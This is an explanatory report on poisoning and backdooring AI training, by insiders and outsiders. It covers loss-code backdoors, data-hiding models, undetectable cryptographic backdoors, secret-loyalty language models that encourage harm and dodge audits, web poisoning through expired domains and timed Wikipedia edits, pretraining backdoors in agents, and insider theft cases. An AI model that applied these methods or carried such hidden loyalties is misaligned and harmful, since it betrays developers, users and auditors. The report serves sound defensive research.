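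Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, changed the part of the training code that computes the loss. The attacker cannot alter the stored data, watch the training run or inspect the finished model. Instead, the altered code takes each batch as it arrives, makes temporary copies with a trigger and the attacker's chosen labels, and adds the model's error on the copies to the ordinary loss:

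loss = α₁ L(x, y) + α₂ L(x*, y*)

Here x and y are the real inputs and labels, and x* and y* are the altered ones. If α₂ is too small, the model does not learn to respond to the trigger, and if α₂ is too large, accuracy on ordinary inputs falls. The attacker cannot tune the α weights by watching the run, so the code calculates them during training.

With this method, the researchers made ImageNet classifiers respond to a single-pixel trigger. Other backdoors changed the model's task. One model normally counted the people in a photograph but identified particular individuals when the trigger was present. In a model that judged film reviews, the trigger was a name that could occur in an ordinary review, so nobody had to alter the input.

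In the toy classifier from the discussion of duplicates, 100 images with the trigger give a w of 100/110, or 0.91, which is enough for the trigger to work. Malicious training code can produce all 100 in memory, so the data store contains no poisoned images. Retraining from scratch with the same code would plant the backdoor again.

The attack leaves evidence in the code, and the extra copies require more computation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed recording the sequence of calculations in a trusted run and comparing later runs with it. This catches added steps if the trusted run was clean. Having a second person read every change to the loss code is simpler, but that person has to understand the calculation well enough to notice a term that does not belong.

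### Making a model carry its own training data

In the third experiment, from *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017), the attacker steals data instead of planting behaviour. The attacker supplies training code to someone with private data. The code runs in a sealed environment and cannot send anything out, and the attacker never sees the run. But the code hides the data in the model, which the attacker later receives or is at least allowed to query.

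An attacker who gets the whole model has three options:

- The code can overwrite the least significant bits of the parameters once training is over. In a network with a million parameters of 32 bits each, the lowest ten bits of each parameter have room for 10 million bits, enough for about 1,200 small grey pictures. Overwriting them changes each parameter by less than one part in 8,000.
- It can add a term to the loss that rewards the parameters θ for correlating with the secret data s, so that training minimises L − λ|corr(θ, s)|.
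- It can push parameters to be positive or negative, with each sign standing for one bit.

The last two look much like regularisation, a standard technique that adds a term to the loss to discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. A reviewer might mistake the malicious term for an unfamiliar version of it.

If the attacker can only query the trained model, the code adds artificial inputs whose labels encode the secret. The model memorises these labels while learning its real task, and the attacker later submits the same inputs and recovers the secret from the answers. A classifier with two possible answers reveals one bit per query, so extracting a 32-by-32-pixel picture in 16 shades of grey would take 4,096 queries.

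In one test with access to the parameters, a text classifier leaked 70 per cent of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy. With queries alone, the researchers accurately reconstructed 17 complete faces from a gender classifier. Both models would have passed the checks the paper assigns to the owner, which are test accuracy and the gap between training and test accuracy. These models were far smaller than current ones, but the argument from spare capacity gets stronger as models gain parameters.

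### Whether the code attacks need an employee

None of these attacks strictly requires an insider. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov assume the attacker is an outside supplier, and they mention subverted code libraries as another route for the attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also consider code that a developer takes from elsewhere. An outsider could change the order of the data through a popular data-loading package.

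Changing a developer's private code, by contrast, requires an account with permission to edit it. An employee also avoids much of the technical difficulty of the attacks in these papers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker cannot observe the training run or the resulting model, whereas a member of the training team can watch the loss curves, test the finished model for the trigger and adjust the attack in the next run. The employee may also know which tests the model has to pass before release.

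Stealing data through a model is useful to fewer insiders. A researcher who can open the training records has easier ways to copy them. The attack helps someone who writes training code for data they cannot read and later receives the model, such as a contractor working with a hospital's records.

Whether an intern could do any of this depends on the team's rules for changing code. Tian was allegedly able to alter code that his colleagues' training depended on. If that is true and nobody had to approve his changes, he also had enough access to attack those models covertly, although nobody has suggested that he tried.

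### Backdoors that nobody can find by testing

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing a finished model can fail completely to reveal such an attack. They considered a dishonest provider that trains a model for a client, but an employee who runs the training could carry out the same attack.

Their most general result uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In a simplified version, the attacker wraps an image classifier in a few lines of code that check whether the least significant bits of some pixels form a valid signature of the rest of the picture. If they do, the program gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it gives the classifier's normal answer. The attacker can sign any picture by changing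 its pixels imperceptibly.

A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. Even if signatures are only 128 bits long, with one valid signature per picture, a random guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. Better methods than guessing might exist, so the proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, as everyday internet security also does. On that assumption, no efficient test that only queries the model can find such an input.

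This guarantee disappears if the tester can read the program, because the code that checks signatures would be visible. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved a second kind of result, for testers who can see all the parameters and the training data. It covers certain simple learning methods that begin by drawing random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, and distinguishing it from the honest distribution would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For one method, random Fourier features, the problem is related to those behind some modern encryption. For a small neural network with one hidden layer of random units, the problem is to find a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data.

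The signature construction works on any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from testing by queries. The constructions that survive inspection cover training methods much simpler than those used for large networks. The paper rules out a general guarantee that testing will find every backdoor, but it does not prove that an employee could hide one in a language model from colleagues who have its parameters.

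"Undetectable" also means only that examining the model would not reveal the attack. An owner who supplied the random numbers, or could verify where they came from, would block the second kind of attack without testing anything. A log showing who changed the program might expose the first kind.

### Hidden loyalties

Researchers have more recently considered what a member of staff might want from a backdoor in a general-purpose assistant, where misreading a road sign is of little use. One possibility is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal, while the model otherwise behaves normally. Davidson and co-authors argued that secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions could help someone seize power with AI.

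In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned (further trained) three openly available Qwen-2.5 language models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to be loyal to a politician. If a user held extreme views and proposed a harmful act that would benefit this politician, the model was to encourage it.

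The training set had 60,237 artificial conversations of three kinds. In the first, the condition held and the model encouraged the user. In the second, the conversation looked similar but the condition was missing, and the model refused. In the third, the act would have benefited a different politician, and the model also refused. Training on the refusals taught the models when to keep the loyalty hidden.

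All three models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the test conversations where they were supposed to, in at most 2.5 per cent of those where the condition was missing, and in at most 1 per cent of those about other politicians. Without the refusals in its training data, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty more often when it was supposed to, at 77 per cent, but it also revealed it in 22 per cent of conversations without the condition and 19 per cent of those about other politicians. Another AI model scored the conversations. The researchers checked 50 of its scores by hand and found five where it had wrongly marked loyalty as present and none where it had missed it, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

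Auditors who could only converse with the models rarely found the loyalty unless they already knew whom it favoured.

Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers gave a language model 100 random conversations from each training mix and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. The model picked out poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the mix, though less precisely as the share fell. At the lowest share, 3.125 per cent, a sample of 100 contains about three poisoned conversations on average and has a 4 per cent chance of containing none. A developer could lower that chance by taking a larger sample.

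At the three lower shares (12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent), the loyalty still appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the relevant conversations. Lamerton and Roger lowered the share by adding harmless conversations, but the model still saw poisoned examples roughly 48,000 times. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger needed fewer than 1,000 examples. Planting the loyalty therefore took a lot of carefully written material at a late stage of training. Someone who prepares a developer's fine-tuning data could arrange this much more easily than a stranger who posts text online.

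An insider who can edit code might also hide the material from the monitor by having the code add it during training, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did with images. Lamerton and Roger did not test this. It would be harder than adding a pixel to an image, because the code would have to store thousands of conversations or fetch them from elsewhere, and either would stand out in a code review.

Davidson and co-authors' concern about leaders also changes the threat model. Requiring a second person to approve each change works against an intern or a data engineer. It is much weaker against an executive who can, without touching the training code, choose the second person, grant exceptions or tell the team that the extra conversations are for a legitimate project.

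### Insiders who take information

The best-documented American cases involve taking information, which doesn't change the developer's models. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential material on the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Former Google engineer stole confidential AI information for Chinese company, feds say* (2024), prosecutors accused him of uploading more than 500 files to personal accounts between May 2022 and May 2023, and of converting files to PDF to get past security systems. Google questioned him in December 2023, about 19 months after the uploads began. He said he wanted the files as examples of his work and did not plan to leave, but within a week he had booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

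Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files described Google's own AI chips, the links between them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large models.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the case as theft for the benefit of the Chinese state. In August, however, the judge acquitted him of espionage because the evidence did not show that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge held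 that the evidence did support the theft convictions, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and about 189,000 dollars in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of 25,000 dollars, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports 2,500.

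Monitoring for transfers to private accounts had a chance of catching Ding in 2022, because copying the files to one, unlike reading them, could not have passed for work.

In the most recent case, which is only an accusation, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. He was arrested on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, OpenAI found a recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company then installed a camera, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. Staff later found a similar device in a bag he had left unattended.

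OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights (the parameters of its models), source code or customer data. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that investigators believe the device had been in place since about 28 September, and that authorities have not publicly established any role for a foreign government. None of the allegations has been proved in court.

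If the allegations are true, Alfozan's job mattered mainly because it got him into the building. He had no authority to enter the room, and a visitor or a cleaner could have planted the same device. His access to company software also helped, since the complaint says he used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars, as employees ordinarily do. The accusation does not involve training infrastructure. A regular search for surveillance equipment found the recorder, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), and OpenAI then reduced his access gradually, in coordination with the FBI, to avoid disrupting the investigation.

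### What so few cases can show

These cases show that staff at AI companies sometimes abuse their access, and that a junior role can be enough to interfere with training. They are of little use for estimating how often this happens, because nobody has published the number of people with comparable access or the number of incidents that companies handled quietly. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed it publicly only in October, after rumours had spread. With fewer rumours, the case might have stayed private.

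The public record also overrepresents attacks that disrupt other people's work, as Tian's interference and Wang's deletion did, because a successful backdoor disrupts nothing and is less likely to be noticed. If, for illustration, a planted backdoor had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered and made public, fourteen companies could each have one and there would still be about an even chance that the public had heard of none. Nobody knows the real figure, but unless it is high, the absence of a backdoor from these four cases is weak evidence that staff have not planted any.

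## Outsiders who poison public training data

Outsiders can tamper with training data without access to a developer's machines, because developers train large models mostly on text and pictures that strangers put online. Hershkovitz (2026) writes in *Data Poisoning Primer* that an attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it.

### How web pages become training data

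Some public datasets contain only web addresses and captions for pictures. LAION-400M lists about 408 million, and its users have to download the pictures from the sites that host them. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves. Other datasets include copies of the content. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its articles twice a month, and Common Crawl regularly publishes a copy of a large part of the web.

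The developer of a language model typically filters such copies and uses what remains for pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using smaller sets of examples that developers usually collect privately. An outsider can change a page before someone copies it, or change a picture after someone has listed its address, but normally has no access to the filters or the post-training data.

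### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could. Their attacker has little money or skill and no inside knowledge. The attacker has only the dataset's published list of web addresses, and cannot add to it or change the captions.

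Their first method, split-view poisoning, exploits the delay between listing a picture and downloading it. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve new pictures at the old addresses. The table shows the share of each dataset that an attacker could have taken over for 1,000 dollars. The last column is that share multiplied by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Pictures listed | On expired domains (%) | Share for $1,000 (%) | Pictures for $1,000 |
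|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29 | at least 0.01 | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51 | at least 0.10 | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71 | at least 0.05 | 204,000 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04 | at least 0.08 | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51 | at least 0.61 | 600 |

An attacker could control the largest shares of small, old datasets, but could control far more pictures for the same money in very large ones. For 60 dollars, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures.

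To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each. They recorded the requests, returned an error message instead of a picture, and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

They then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. To make a model call a chosen photograph an apple, for example, they put that photograph at 1,000 addresses (0.00025 per cent of the dataset) whose captions already mentioned apples. The attack worked for six of ten targets, and a similar one made a filter for sexual images reject nine of ten harmless pictures. All these results come from a single training run.

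In the second method, frontrunning, an attacker edits a Wikipedia article shortly before a program saves it to the site's published copy. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time would rarely end up in that copy. But the program works through the articles in order of their ID numbers, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They estimated that at least 6.5 per cent of well-timed malicious edits to the English edition would enter the copy, where they would remain after editors had corrected the live page. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. The researchers made no edits and worked from Wikipedia's edit history, so the figures don't account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit.

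Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs of real attacks by checking for sites that had changed both their owner and their pictures. They found one in CC-3M, whose new owner was serving advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. Hershkovitz lists the "Wikipedia and LAION attacks" among real-world cases, but Carlini and colleagues altered neither source. His example of the Pravda network is closer to a real attack. This Russian-linked operation places manipulated content on open sites, including several Wikipedia editions, where developers may later collect it for training, but this alone does not show that any model has been poisoned.

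### What dataset maintainers changed

After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded.

Checking pictures against their original hashes is optional, and it discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because sites had resized or re-encoded the others. A developer who requires matching hashes therefore loses more than 60 per cent of the pictures still available. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include hashes.

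The conference reviewers objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. Both points are fair. The flaw is easy to fix in principle, but many maintainers and users have reasons not to fix it.

For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that trusted editors could correct it. They estimated that a one-day delay would catch 90 per cent of vandalism, compared with 50 per cent for a five-minute delay. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that Wikipedia adopted either proposal.

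These defences assume honest maintainers. An employee of the maintainer who swaps a picture before computing its hash produces a perfect match.

They also do little for the wider web, where nobody holds a trusted original. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public discussion interfaces, which let visitors add text to other people's web pages, so an attacker does not have to buy a domain or edit an encyclopedia. They also introduced HalfLife, which estimates how much injected text remains after crawling and filtering, a step that earlier work had largely ignored. They conclude that such pages are a possible route into pretraining data.

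### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the study in October 2025. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the pretraining data to try to make the models write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Each document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random word fragments.

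The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged, and all the models ended with increases above 200.

The main models had about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of training text per parameter, so for the largest model the arithmetic is:

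- training text: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens
- poison: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
- share: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016 per cent

The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text, about 22 times their share for the largest model, but the attack worked no better on the smallest model. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the data, which for the largest model would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of this length.

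When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a percentage of the training data, larger training sets don't make an outsider's job harder, and they provide more places to plant the documents. An attacker using Wikipedia, at the estimated success rate of 6.5 per cent per edit, would need about 3,850 well-timed edits to get 250 poisoned documents into a copy of the site. That many edits would be conspicuous, but a small group could make them.

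The toy classifier from the discussion of duplicates suggests why clean data may not dilute a backdoor. Its score for the trigger depends only on the number of images that carry the trigger, so adding a million images without it would not change the score. Real models don't isolate the trigger in this way, because the same parameters handle everything the model has learned. Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

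Anthropic argues in its own summary of the study that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem to, because their main difficulty is getting any page into the training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make it longer. This is mostly persuasive, although one long page may not fully substitute for many separate ones. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned samples into the same training batches, the model had to be trained on more of them for the attack to work.

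The fixed number applies to backdoors, and an outsider who wants to make a model worse at everything still has to control a share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a language model's perplexity on clean text rose when a share ε of its pretraining data was poisoned. The relative increase was roughly

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and the length of its training. In the simplest theoretical case a is 2. If the number of poisoned documents then stays fixed while the training set becomes ten times larger, ε falls to a tenth and the damage to a hundredth. The exponents in the experiments were not whole numbers, and much of the paper is an attempt to explain why.

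### Whether the backdoor survives

The 250-document result is limited in scope. The models learned to write gibberish, which is easy to teach and does little harm. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far below the frontier, and none of the pretrained models went through the post-training that a commercial assistant receives. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats the result as making such poisoning more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

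In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included post-training. They trained models to work as agents that type commands into a computer, and poisoned only the pretraining data. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. The attacker could replace that program at any time without altering the model again.

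One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a targeted company's machines. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the attack worked after post-training, when 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned.

| Parameters | File path trigger | Rare string trigger |
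|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The poisoned documents that produced these figures stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent were much less effective, reaching only 3.2 per cent with the file path trigger on the largest model. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

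These percentages are the share of prompts for which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. A score of 92.7 per cent is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8 per cent for a single attempt. That rate may be enough for an attacker whose trigger comes up every day, but the result is weaker than the table suggests.

The strong result also used a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, which works out to about 500,000 documents. At Hu and colleagues' lowest rate, 0.0005 per cent or 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single training run. They did not test the file path trigger at such low rates. An outsider who wants a working agent backdoor may therefore need far more than 250 documents, though nobody has established how many.

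Experiments in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) are more encouraging for defenders. Poisoning 90 (2 per cent) of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that taught models to refuse harmful requests planted a backdoor that worked on over 90 per cent of prompts with the trigger. Clean preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated it. The same type of training only reduced the success rate of Hu and colleagues' backdoor from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent, possibly because training a model to prefer harmless answers directly opposes a backdoor against refusals but has no bearing on how the model handles a file path.

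### What filters can miss

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because developers can inspect their data after the attacker has committed to it. But a filter can only catch poisoned documents that differ detectably from ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing, and the file path trigger contains no unusual characters.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned fine-tuning examples sometimes failed to plant a backdoor on its own but planted one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The model learned from the clean examples that the trigger, not the task, distinguished the poisoned ones. A developer who tests suspicious examples in isolation could therefore wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

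Searching the training data for the harmful behaviour may also fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens to teach language models a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in the training data. Their purpose was benign: to let dataset owners detect whether someone has trained on their data.

### Insider and outsider on five points

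Insiders are better placed than outsiders to choose particular victim records, because outsiders cannot see private data. This advantage is smaller with public datasets such as LAION-400M, whose captions anyone can search. Carlini and colleagues searched those captions to find their targets, but they could replace only images whose domains were for sale.

An insider can also see the final dataset. An outsider may know which websites a developer collects but not which pages remain after filtering, or what else the developer mixes in. Hu and colleagues' attacker also does not know the format of the agent's conversations, which an employee could look up, so the researchers wrote their imitation conversations in 32 other formats. Clarke and colleagues' result makes knowledge of the dataset more useful, since the effect of poisoned examples depends on the clean ones around them. The insider's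 advantage largely disappears if the developer trains on a published, already filtered collection, such as the FineWeb corpus that Hu and colleagues used.

The engineer's biggest advantage over an outsider is that she can check whether the poison survived filtering, as she could with her copied photographs, and add more documents before training begins if hers are missing. An outsider who owns a domain can see that someone downloaded its contents, but not whether they survived filtering. HalfLife offers an estimate at best. If a filter keeps one page in ten, the attacker has to post 2,500 pages to get 250 through, and more if the filter keeps fewer than estimated. The attacker can try the trigger after the model's release, but if nothing happens, the filter may have removed the pages or later training may have removed the backdoor. The attacker may then have to wait a year for another chance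 to find out.

Insiders can time their poisoning within a training run better than outsiders can. Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, so an attacker benefits from adding poison late, and the last stages use private data that outsiders cannot reach. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but a contractor with that access is an insider. Outsiders can time a Wikipedia edit to appear in a saved copy of the site, but they may not know when, or whether, a developer will use that copy. However, outsiders can wait longer. An attacker who buys a domain today can poison every later download from it for as long as they keep paying for it, whereas an employee may change teams or lose the job before the right training run begins.

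An outsider is harder to identify than an insider. The developer would have to trace a strange behaviour to a few hundred documents among billions, and then to a person who may have used a false name in another country. If an insider added the files, the firm should be able to tell from its logs which account was used. But an insider with access to the deletion tool may be able to remove those files, while an outsider's pages remain in dated copies of the web that anyone can search.

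An employee could also use inside knowledge to poison public data from outside. Someone who knows which sites the developer collects and which pages its filters keep could post poisoned data from home under a false name, then check at work whether it had entered the training data. The developer's logs would show only an employee reading training data, which is part of the job.

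## Why researchers assume an insider, and who can reach training data in practice

An outsider can poison a model only if its developer trains on data that outsiders can change. To find out how common this is, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. The anonymous 43-question survey ran from 21 April to 6 July 2023, and they recruited participants through social media, LinkedIn and online groups for AI practitioners. About a third of the participants worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and just over half had models in production.

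### Access by third parties

The questions about access concerned third parties. The table gives the answers as shares of all 271 participants, 70 of whom left some of the questionnaire blank.

| Answer | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Third parties cannot reach the training data | 71.6 |
| The training data is public | 6.6 |
| Third parties can reach the training data and also submit inputs to the model | 4.7 |
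| Third parties can submit inputs to the model | 39.5 |

The 4.7 per cent figure is the relevant one for backdoors, since an attacker working alone has to poison the training data and later show the trigger to the model. It represents only about 13 respondents. Grosse and colleagues put the survey's margin of error at around 6 percentage points, but that assumes a random sample, and the respondents were volunteers.

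The researchers compared participants' answers with the attacks in published papers. Of 16 poisoning papers listed in an earlier survey, 13 altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data and three altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10 to 30 per cent and 12 altered less. Among the participants, 30.3 per cent used no data from public sources, and 20.4 per cent took less than a tenth of their data from them. At most 10.7 per cent took 10 to 30 per cent of their data from public sources, the range that most of the papers studied. This figure is an estimate because the questionnaire offered no answer between 15 and 25 per cent.

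Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers overestimate attackers' access. For outsiders, the overestimate is probably larger than these figures suggest, since one attacker seldom controls all the public data that a company uses. But an engineer who loads a company's data could alter a tenth of it, so the access assumed in the same papers is plausible for an insider.

Training data that third parties cannot reach may still have come from the internet, where an outsider could poison it. Among participants who reported inaccessible training data, 47.1 per cent used nothing from public sources, about 42 per cent took at least 1 per cent of their data from public sources, and 10 per cent took more than three quarters of their data from them.

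### What the answers leave out

Participants could answer that their training data was accessible to third parties, accessible under access control, or not accessible at all. The paper gives no figure for "under access control" and appears to count it as no access. The 71.6 per cent corresponds to 194 people, but no whole number of people out of 194 rounds to 47.1 per cent. All the published shares in the breakdown by public sources fit a group of 121. The most likely explanation is that 121 people answered "not accessible at all" and the other 73 answered "under access control". Some of those 73 may work at companies that give access to certain third parties, such as a labelling contractor.

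A contractor with that kind of access is an insider, but Grosse and colleagues classify people differently. They group employees and clients as people within a company and treat a third party as more or less anyone. Participants may have used other definitions.

The survey shows why many attacks need an insider, but not how many insiders could carry one out. It had no questions about how many employees could change the training data or whether a colleague had to approve the change. At almost every company, at least one person can change the data, because someone had to assemble it.

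It does contain one figure relevant to insiders. If an employee plants a backdoor for an accomplice outside the company to use, the accomplice only has to submit inputs to the model. 39.5 per cent of companies allowed third parties to do this, about eight times the share that gave them both kinds of access. This figure measures opportunity and doesn't measure how many employees would want to plant a backdoor.

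Participants could also have overlooked some routes into their data. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the survey covers only channels that practitioners know about, and more recent work describes several that are easy to miss:

- *WAPP* (2026) examines a firewall for websites that learns its rules from live traffic, so every visitor contributes training data.
- *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that users could shift a model's behaviour by gaming the feedback that a developer collects to improve it.
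- In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker publishes a benchmark, or a dataset that supposedly improves scores on one, and waits for developers to train on it.

A company exposed to any of these could sincerely report that third parties had no access to its training data.

The results are limited evidence about the largest developers. Over half of the participants worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features, which suggests small models of business data, and training sets on the scale of ImageNet were rare. Companies with more mature AI projects tended to use less public data, although the correlation was weak, at −0.24. Where this pattern holds, attackers would need an insider more often at experienced companies, but it does not hold for developers of large language models, which train on much of the web.

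More recent surveys have not filled the gap. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports interviews with industry professionals about how worried they were, whether company policies dealt with attacks on machine learning, and how far time, money and performance affected the adoption of defences. Its hypotheses did not cover who could reach the training data.

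Companies are also reluctant to discuss their systems. Two large multinationals refused to take part in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) after internal risk assessments, and the researchers settled for 15 interviews at smaller firms. A company that refuses such an interview is unlikely to publish how many of its employees could sabotage its systems. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers give regulators evidence about their insider defences in confidence, because the details would help a malicious insider. Researchers would then still lack the figure, even if regulators learned it.

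### How often papers assume an insider

Researchers do not seem to assume a malicious employee very often. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, finds two main threat models in work on backdoors. Either the attacker can only alter the training data, or the victim outsources training and the attacker controls the entire process. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives two examples of what it calls the standard threat model, in which someone publishes a poisoned dataset on GitHub or Hugging Face, or a hired trainer returns a compromised model. The attackers in *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) gain access through large-scale data collection, commercial machine learning services or outsourced training.

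A hired trainer is an insider because the contract gives them access to the client's data and control of the training run. Researchers therefore often consider insiders of this kind, but rarely employees. Ye and colleagues are typical in mentioning an internal attacker only once.

Most papers specify what the attacker can reach but not who the attacker is. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) divides cyber threats in general into insider and outsider threats, but sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's knowledge. A "white-box" attacker knows the model's design and can reach the model or its training data, while a "black-box" attacker can only use the public service, because the rest sits on a private company network. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, uses the same labels. An employee with the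 right permissions and a burglar who has copied the files are both white-box attackers, although a company would need very different measures to stop them.

None of these surveys counts papers by the attacker's job, so the share that assumes an employee is unknown.

### Planning for the worst case

One reason to assume an insider is that a defence should hold against the strongest attacker it may face. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) defines security relative to adversaries who have more or less access to the system. Suppose A_out is the set of actions open to an outsider and A_in the set open to an insider. If A_in contains everything in A_out, then

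max harm over A_out ≤ max harm over A_in

A defence that limits the harm an insider can do then limits the harm from an outsider at least as much. For instance, a pre-release test that catches every model an engineer has made inaccurate will also catch any that a stranger has made inaccurate.

The argument is valid, but a company that judges defences only by the worst case can end up rejecting useful ones. Many defences depend on something that staff look after. In all the threat models that *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* reviews, the defender has a trusted set of clean data to use as a reference for spotting anomalies. A stranger who poisons a web page cannot touch that set, but the engineer who loads the data may have put it together herself. A defence that is worthless against her could still be excellent against the stranger.

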